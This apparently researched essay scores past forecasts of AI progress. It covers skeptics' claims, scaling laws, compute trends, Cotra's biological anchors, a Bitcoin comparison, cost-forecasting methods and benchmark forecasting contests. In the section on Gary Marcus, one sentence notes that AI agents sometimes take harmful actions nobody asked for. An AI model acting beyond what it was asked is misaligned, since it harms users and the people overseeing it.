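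The biggest money forecasts for AI are slightly older, but people quoted them throughout the period. PwC, a consultancy, estimated in 2017 that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. McKinsey's 2018 figure was about $13 trillion, and it assumed that companies would adopt five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, advanced machine learning and software that automates routine office steps. PwC's definition was broader, covering any computer system that senses its surroundings, thinks, learns and acts. Neither firm based its estimate on a program that writes essays and software on request. In 2023 McKinsey published a separate estimate for generative AI of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, as an addition to its earlier work. The 2017 and 2018 forecasts are *not yet due*. If they come true, it may be because of generative AI, which the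 two firms barely considered when they made them.

### What the skeptics got right

In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that companies were training models on more text than anyone could document. They also argued that this text carries the prejudices of the people who write most of the internet, and that readers would trust fluent output with no knowledge behind it.

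All three warnings have held up. OpenAI described the mix of data behind GPT-3, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both the mix and the model's size. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and that training on human ratings didn't remove the prejudice. Leading models still often guess at facts and word the guesses as confidently as the truth.

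A year earlier, Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because it never encounters the things that words refer to. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. In OpenAI's tests that year, the largest GPT-3 model got every two-digit addition right. The argument about meaning can survive this, since it depends on what one takes meaning to be, but the forecast of what text-trained systems could do failed within months.

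Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made the broader version of the claim in his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He pointed out that scaling laws, the formulas relating a model's error to its size and training, were only observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law had slowed. He also thought that reliable AI would need explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. Progress did not stall in 2022. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Marcus still has a partial defense, because many of these systems rely on older symbolic tools, such as programs that check proofs. He was also right that reliability would lag, since the same agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

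Marcus later offered Elon Musk a bet on five things AI wouldn't be able to do by 2029. One was converting proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems now do for long research proofs. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that prediction still looks likely to hold. The bet is *not yet due*.

The most specific skeptical forecast is in the blog post *larger language models may disappoint you*, which takes the argument for scaling seriously and sets it out step by step. It then predicts that larger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The post says they would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". A computer-checked proof of an open problem is more than text that sounds like reasoning, so this forecast is *missed*.

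### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about AI, cars and spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, which is rare among pundits.

A month after ChatGPT appeared, Brooks (2023) told his readers to "calm down". He wrote that large language models "may find a niche", and that the novelty would wear off as people found it hard to build real systems with them. He gave no date, but a system that does a day of a programmer's work has much more than a niche use.

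Brooks (2026) asked in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* whether he had seen language models coming and answered "No and yes". The "yes" refers to his 2018 prediction that people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that it would come from papers already published. Language models took off in 2023, and the key paper behind them dates from June 2017.

However, Brooks predicted in his 2018 table that the next big thing would be "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, he wrote in that row that people were converging on "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with symbols, though he added that one might classify ChatGPT as an example. Judged on its original wording, the prediction is *not yet due*.

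Brooks has done much better on robots. He predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reported in mid-2026 that nobody had solidly demonstrated even one of those tasks. But most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", so they come true if nothing happens. Someone who always predicts "not yet" will build up a good record but miss the exceptions. In his 2023 post, Brooks also predicted, without giving dates, that the metaverse was going nowhere, which looks right, and that existing cryptocurrencies would lose their remaining value, which hasn't happened.

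### Why Gwern changed his mind

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American essayist with no post at a laboratory or university, drew a very different conclusion from GPT-3 in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that once engineers have a network design that works at any size, making it bigger and training it on more data will produce more sophisticated behavior, without a new idea at each step. He has edited the essay since, so some of it was written after 2020.

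Gwern explains why predicting text would lead to something like intelligence by following a model's error as it falls. That error is measured in bits per character, which is roughly how many yes-or-no questions someone with the model's predictions would still need to ask to identify the next character.

| Average error (bits per character) | What the model can do by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, since it treats every character as equally likely |
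| About 5 | Use common letters more often than rare ones |
| 3 to 4 | Spell real words |
| Under 3 | Put words together that belong to the same subject |
| About 2 | Write some sentences that make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Predict text as well as a person does |

The last improvements in a language model's predictions reduce its error only slightly but require the most understanding. If a story says that Janelle ate some ice cream, a person knows the next pronoun is probably "she". Always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, reduces a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or that a character who died on page 10 can't speak on page 12, reduces the average error even less. A model that keeps improving therefore has to learn such things once it has learned everything easier.

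Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him and had felt like "a magic trick". He thought the method might need more text than exists or models far too big to build, or might stop improving once it had learned grammar. He had also suspected, from models built shortly before GPT-3, that the gains from size were already shrinking. He changed his mind when OpenAI published measurements of a much larger model, whose error had fallen about as far as the earlier curve implied.

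Gwern used the curve to project the error of a future model trained with up to 1,000 times the computing power, but the curve did not show what such a model would be able to do. His answer to that was "I don't know", and he knew of nobody else who did. He also knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

Gwern explained why OpenAI got there first. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the money and the computers, but in his view DeepMind believed that researchers would have to invent the components of intelligence one at a time. He thought OpenAI couldn't compete at that, so it bet on larger models. He quoted an estimate that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, a small sum for testing a forecast.

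Gwern was much worse at predicting what companies would do. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, but by May 2022 several organizations had built their own versions, as he acknowledged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022). There he predicted that the big companies would be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT's success made them do it within months, and he later called the forecast his "most important wrong prediction". In the same piece he made the excellent guess that mathematics might produce a surprise, because language models were getting better at code and could be combined with methods of searching for proofs.

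### A history of 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could think of, then wrote 2023 as if that account had come true, and continued this way to 2026.

| Year | What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
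| 2022 | Companies tune big models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November |
| 2023 | Training a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the hype is "insane" | Costs passed $100 million, and the hype was enormous |
| 2024 | The US restricts chip exports to China, the chip shortage eases, and hype begins to fade | The restrictions came in 2022, the shortage got worse, and hype kept growing |
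| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger | They did make models run longer, but also built bigger ones |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work, and internet users live in separate zones of AI-driven propaganda | The assistants arrived, but the zones did not |

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions. Alexander had just written a new scenario with him, so he wasn't a neutral judge. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is less favorable. It splits Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions, and its yearly figures add up to 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 in 2022 to 7 of 16 in 2024. These numbers are rough, because the grader spent about an hour and relied mostly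 on intuition. Easy predictions, such as that driverless cars would still be rare in 2023, also count as much as hard ones.

The scenario as a whole is *partly met*, but that rating understates how well it did, because a story with dozens of linked details is bound to get many of them wrong. Kokotajlo anticipated this complaint in 2021 and asked anyone who held the errors against him to produce an equally detailed account of their own from the same year that had done better. The challenge is fair, but hardly anyone would have gone back to the scenario if it had failed.

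Kokotajlo explained his method in an interview with the magazine editor Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He extrapolated the growth in model size that he had seen in the work of Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, and kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can generate text, which gives a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself before it answers, and several models can then check and direct one another. He said he had been lucky with the exact years.

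He got one of the steps wrong. He expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games, above all Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Developers instead trained the models on math, coding and web research problems. He also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

### What experts and forecasters expected

Katja Grace, who runs the project AI Impacts, has surveyed people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 she and her colleagues received 352 responses. The main question was when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the years by which the respondents, taken together,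 gave each outcome a 50 percent chance.

| Question | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so forecasts of when AI could do every task and every occupation should give similar dates. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the dates were 77 years apart. Gwern's complaint that AI researchers had "no coherent model" of progress was rude, but this gap supports it.

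GPT-2 and GPT-3 both came out between the first two surveys, but the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved up by only two years. More than 700 researchers answered the second survey in the summer of 2022, when GPT-3 was two years old and its results were public. After ChatGPT came out, the date moved up by twelve years in a single year.

The dates forecast for both questions have not yet arrived, but some narrower forecasts can already be compared with events. In 2016 the experts' middle estimate for when a machine could write a good high-school essay was 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. Their estimate for when a machine would routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals was around 2060. The machine also had to come up with the theorems, so this year's proofs of open problems don't fully qualify, but 2060 now looks decades too late.

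Forecasters on Metaculus reacted faster. One of its questions asks when a single AI system will pass four tests: convincing judges in a typed conversation that it is human, working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, beating three quarters of students on the math section of the SAT, and exploring the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast moved from the early 2040s in early 2022 to around 2030 by the end of that spring. Google had just published PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3, and DeepMind had published Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm.

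A stricter Metaculus question also requires the system to assemble a model car. Its median forecast went from the 2050s to roughly 2040 over the same year. These tests are far easier than doing every task better than people, so the dates can't be compared directly with those in the surveys, but the changes in the forecasts can. Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier by a decade or more because of research papers, half a year before ChatGPT's release, while the AI researchers surveyed hardly changed theirs.

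### Good arguments or a measured trend?

The quality of the arguments is a poor guide to who turned out to be right. Bender and Koller argued carefully but misjudged what text-trained systems could do. Gwern's argument about prediction was no more certain than theirs, and for years he didn't believe it himself.

The better forecasters all based their predictions on measurements. OpenAI had measured how error fell as models grew, Gwern noticed that the largest model yet had stayed near that trend, and Kokotajlo began from the growth in model size. Others did the same more narrowly. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, for example, uses the test scores of eight models of different sizes to project the scores of larger ones. People forecasting the metaverse in 2022 had no such measurements to extend.

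But the trend alone wasn't enough, because someone still had to judge whether a falling error would turn into useful abilities. The skeptical blog post described the same trend and predicted that little would come of it. The believers needed an argument as well as the trend. They also had evidence that GPT-3 had gained abilities GPT-2 lacked, but they were guessing that this would happen again.

In 2020 it was reasonable, but not safe, to guess that the trend would continue. Kokotajlo himself expected growth in model size to stall around 2024, and a forecaster who trusted the trend more would have done better on that point.

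Gwern and Kokotajlo made their worst mistakes about people and institutions. Gwern misjudged how companies would behave, and Kokotajlo misjudged propaganda and chip factories. For some of these, such as propaganda, they had no measurements over time to work from, and their guesses were no better than anyone else's.

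## Did growth in computing power give a signal?

Growth in computing power was a poor signal on its own. Computing power was one of the few things about AI that anyone could measure year by year before 2022, and it was growing extremely fast, but the computing power behind Bitcoin had grown even faster. AI differed from Bitcoin in how much its results improved with more computing power.

### How fast training grew

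Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *AI and compute* (OpenAI, May 2018) reported that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, which recognized images, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI warned that nobody could tell from the past how long the trend would last, or what would happen while it did.

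Two guest posts on the AI Impacts blog drew gloomier conclusions from the same data. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) argued that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* pointed out that the trend could easily be read the opposite way. If the progress of 2012 to 2018 took 300,000 times as much computing, then progress is expensive and should slow when companies stop increasing their spending so quickly.

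Carey was right that the pace couldn't last. Extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-3 in May 2020 gives a 500-fold increase in training compute, but the actual increase was about 1.5-fold. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 notable systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found a likely reason. Training compute for most systems since 2010 had doubled about every six months. In late 2015 large companies began a separate group of far bigger models, whose training compute doubled about every ten months. OpenAI had drawn one line through both groups, so the jump between them looked like faster growth. The ten-month figure was uncertain because it rested on 16 models that the researchers had assigned to the group after seeing the data, and they said the apparent slowdown might be noise.

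Sevilla later co-founded Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the series up to date. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in computing power for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, computing power doubles every 5.2 months.

We can test the older trends by starting from GPT-3. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a 1,600-fold increase in 62 months, or 10.6 doublings.

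| Trend | Doubling time (months) | Growth over 62 months |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 24 | 6-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 9.9 | 77-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, main trend since 2010 | 6 | 1,300-fold |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 3.4 | 310,000-fold |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4, actual | 5.8 | 1,600-fold |

The six-month trend did very well. But GPT-3 was one of the very large models, so a forecaster who followed the 2022 analysis closely would have used the ten-month trend and guessed 20 times too low.

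The recent figures are also less reliable than the old ones, because the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing how much computing they use. Epoch AI had to estimate the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. An estimate made that way can't be evidence that more computing leads to higher scores.

### What a scaling law predicts

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. If *L* is the average error in predicting the next token and *C* is the training compute, then:

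*L* ∝ *C*^(−*α*), with *α* about 0.05

Ten times the compute cuts the error by 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 percent. Halving the error would take about a million times as much compute.

An 11 percent improvement can matter more than it seems to, partly because a model can't eliminate all of its error. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A model can only reduce the rest, so a small cut in total error may be a large share of the possible improvement. Kaplan and colleagues raised this point in their own paper.

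The curve held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest model used to fit it had only 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it would break down at around 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than three times what GPT-3 used a few months later. They said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, but it was still a reason to expect the curve to break down soon.

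The trouble came from their recipe for using more compute. With ten times the compute, a developer was supposed to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text, so big models would eventually have too little text to learn from. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that model size and text should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

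Kaplan's team had measured short training runs incorrectly. Developers normally make large adjustments to a model at first and shrink them toward the end. The team had estimated the error of short runs by reading it off partway through long ones, before the adjustments had shrunk. This made training on less text look worse than it was, and the distortion favored bigger models over more text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their correction by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. The best ratio of parameters to training text isn't fixed either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that models trained on better text need less of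 it.

Gwern found, when he tried to look beyond GPT-3, that a falling error doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes 11 percent of its attempts, while one at 95 percent finishes 60 percent and one at 99 percent finishes 90 percent. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden new skill, and nobody in 2020 knew how a given fall in error would be spread across the thousands of skills used in predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to the economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

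### Cotra's forecast from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most ambitious attempt to use these trends to forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI. She defined this as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster.

Her model had four inputs: the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, how fast better methods would reduce that requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast companies would raise their spending. The forecast date was when companies could first afford the required compute.

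Nobody knew how much computing transformative AI would require, so Cotra used several estimates from biology, or "biological anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. Some were based on the computing done by a human brain, and an extremely high one was based on the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history. The resulting median date was in the early 2050s.

Cotra (2022) brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave it a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what would count as transformative and surprisingly fast progress.

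Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox later compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, which most people would have thought harder to guess. But she had expected training methods to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the real figure was around 200 percent. The compute available for training, adjusted for better methods, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

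A simplified calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers get there in about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth they get there in under 12. (Cotra's own model gave a later date than the first figure, partly because she expected spending growth to slow.)

Cotra's estimate of how fast methods would improve came mainly from one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 44-fold, or by half about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, because people can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for a system that doesn't exist. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching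 AlexNet had become easy.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that Cotra's elaborate model mostly depended on Moore's law continuing. He also briefly noted that the forecast for methods rested on a single paper, which turned out to be the more important objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, distrusted the biological guesses and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He concluded that Cotra's dates were too late, and that conclusion looks better than his reason for it, since deep learning has so far kept improving without being replaced. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the safety organization Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for very uncertain inputs, which made the model overconfident.

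In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. That is a reasonable use, but the method may have failed at the early end of the range, because the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

Cotra's forecast is *not yet due*. When Crox put the corrected inputs into a later version of the model, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favor because it matches current opinion, but current opinion is itself a forecast. Some people still defend a date around 2050 for transformative AI in Cotra's strict sense, since even very capable AI may not speed up the whole economy tenfold.

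### The Bitcoin comparison

Computers called miners compete to solve Bitcoin's puzzles by making huge numbers of guesses. The first to succeed adds the next block of payments and earns new bitcoins. When Bitcoin started in January 2009, the puzzle took about 4.3 billion guesses on average, so about 7 million guesses a second could solve one every ten minutes. By January 2019 the puzzle was about 5.6 trillion times harder, and miners were making around 40 billion billion guesses a second.

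Bitcoin's computing power doubled 42 times in ten years, or once every 2.8 months. Anyone who ranked technologies by growth in computing power at the start of 2019 would have put Bitcoin ahead of AI.

The extra computing didn't let Bitcoin handle more payments, because its software keeps blocks arriving at about the same rate. After every 2,016 blocks, the software checks how long they took and resets the difficulty of mining so that the next 2,016 should take two weeks. If miners double their computing power, blocks arrive every five minutes for about a week, then the difficulty doubles and they arrive every ten minutes again. Each block has limited room, so the network's capacity has barely grown, and only through changes to the block format. Payments took as long in the autumn of 2025 as in January 2019, although miners had roughly 25 times as much computing power.

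Growth in Bitcoin's mining power is weak evidence that people find the network useful. Miners buy machines when the coins they earn are worth more, so mining power partly follows the price. Bitcoin's defenders would say that the computing makes the network more secure, because anyone who wanted to rewrite the ledger would have to outcompute all the honest miners, which costs more as mining grows. That is a real benefit for people who hold a lot of bitcoin.

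Language models improved with more computing power. Among the eight models whose test scores OpenAI published with GPT-3, the larger ones did better on most of the tasks. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have asked what ten times the computing power would do for Bitcoin and for language models. Bitcoin's software showed that the network would not be able to process any more payments. For language models, anybody could calculate how much the error would fall, and the results from the eight models made it reasonable to bet on higher scores on many tasks.

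The useful signal was how much added computing improved performance on tasks that people care about. Performance has to be measured on those tasks because compute alone doesn't determine it. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher with about the same compute. Similarly, IBM's quantum computers gained qubits on schedule for years, but high error rates kept the extra qubits from being of much use.

### How far to trust a falling cost

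The same question applies to any measured trend, and economists have tested it thoroughly for technology costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They forecast costs as if from a past date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

Two simple rules predicted costs best. Under a general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for it. The two rules are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, which makes their predictions similar. If investment stopped, though, costs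 would keep falling under Moore's law but stall under Wright's.

The forecasts were useful but had wide margins. Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The high end was four times the low end for 2020 and more than 27 times the low end for 2030.

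Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year, with the shocks adding up. For a forecast *τ* years ahead from *m* years of data, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to:

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

If a technology follows a trend with random yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to h + h²/m, where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from the shocks, and the second from error in estimating the trend. For a ten-year forecast, the formula gives 10 + 100/5 = 30 with five years of data and about 13 with 30 years. A forecaster in 2020 had only a few years of data on large language models, so a ten-year forecast needed a very wide range.

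Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar panels, during which the cost fell by about 10 percent a year. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and continuing the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030. Their formula, which includes a term for shocks that last more than one year, gives a typical error of a factor of about 2.8 in either direction, or a range of roughly $0.05 to $0.42. They estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10 per watt, so the cost fell faster than the central forecast but stayed within their range.

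Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than any other cost in the data, and its yearly deviations from the trend were about as large as the yearly trend. This is a warning for AI forecasters, because AI trends are faster than almost all the trends in the data.

The results apply only to technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the results could not have helped someone in 2020 predict whether blockchains or quantum computers would improve at all.

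### What could end the trend

Epoch AI expects the computing power used for training to keep growing through 2030, but it has identified several things that could slow that growth. One is the length of training runs, which has been increasing about 1.4-fold each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that leading models will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, annual growth in computing power would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

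Chips are a tighter limit, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. Leading companies can outpace chip sales for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI notes that others still hold most of them. Once the leading companies' share is large, their growth depends on chip production, which would be hard to speed up because spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year.

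The table shows what each case would mean from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The last column is only a rough guide, because it uses the 2020 scaling law far outside the range where anyone tested it.

| Case | Growth per year | Growth over four years | Fall in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current trend continues | 5-fold | 625-fold | 28% |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | about 160-fold | 22% |
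| Companies grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 17% |

Even in the slowest case, a model in 2030 would have 39 times the training compute of one today, and better methods would add to that.

The largest AI data centers are approaching a gigawatt of electricity use, roughly that of a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that companies can build one of that size in about two years. The largest one Epoch knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much a little over a year later. Single sites are therefore growing much more slowly than training compute, so developers may have to spread a run over several of them.

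The scaling laws imply that the supply of text could limit further growth. Longterm Wiki, which summarizes research by Epoch AI, puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and says developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If compute grows fivefold a year and the text needed grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann's recipe implies, developers need 2.2 times as much text each year. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2028. But developers already train models on text written by other models, and on math and coding problems with answers a program can check, so running out of human text would not necessarily stop them.

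A slowdown might also come from disappointing returns. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it but wasn't much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A forecaster who counted only computing operations would have ranked Grok 4 first. Some researchers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better methods. If they are right, extra computing still improves models for companies that know how to use it.

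## Did benchmark progress give a signal?

Benchmark progress did give a signal, but almost everyone who used it before mid-2022 underestimated future progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, so researchers can compare models on the same test. The public scores showed that language models were getting better at exam questions, but professional forecasters and the researchers who wrote the tests badly underestimated how fast the scores would rise.

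### Two hard tests

Models beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and its harder successor lasted about as long. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark meant to last longer. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. People without special training scored 34.5 percent, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90 percent.

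"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The three smaller versions scored about 25 percent, which is chance level. The largest, 13 times the size of the next, scored 43.9 percent. A forecaster who had seen only the three smaller versions' results would probably have predicted no progress.

The MATH benchmark looked harder still. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one of them, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can choose (seven). A model has to produce the exact answer, so guessing hardly helps. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got eight right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical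 Olympiad got 18.

The best model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics, scored 6.9 percent. The much larger GPT-3, without that training, scored 5.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in model size and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent, compared with GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹. They concluded that progress would need new methods and not just bigger models.

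### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had helped create both tests, funded prizes for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters had to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognizing actions in short videos, and a test of labeling small pictures altered to fool the system. Forecasters assigned probabilities to the possible scores, and the table shows their central estimates for the first year.

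| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did well on video but were somewhat too optimistic about the altered pictures. The altered-picture test measures whether a system resists deliberate attempts to fool it, so the only area where progress fell short of the forecast was a safety property.

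The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated ranges would miss two or more only about 5 percent of the time. They weren't fully independent, because a good year for language models raises scores on both MATH and MMLU. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, notes that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely.

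Weak incentives might explain some of this, since the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score without those limits. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50 percent by 2026, and the score passed 50 percent in June 2022.

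The original forecasts did no better in the later years of the contest. In 2021 the forecasters expected a MATH score of 21 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. The actual score was 69.6 percent in June 2023. By the start of 2025 it was 94.8 percent, according to Metaculus' *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021).

### What happened on 30 June 2022

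Google published the 50.3 percent score, from its Minerva model, on the day of the contest's first deadline. The previous best was about 7 percent, so the forecasters would have looked too optimistic if the deadline had been a day earlier.

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains where Minerva's gain came from. Google started with PaLM, its largest language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages, keeping the formulas that earlier collections of text had often dropped. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before answering. Finally, it produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. Voting can find the correct answer even when most attempts fail, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model is right in 30 percent of its attempts and its mistakes are scattered over dozens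 of different numbers, the correct answer wins the vote.

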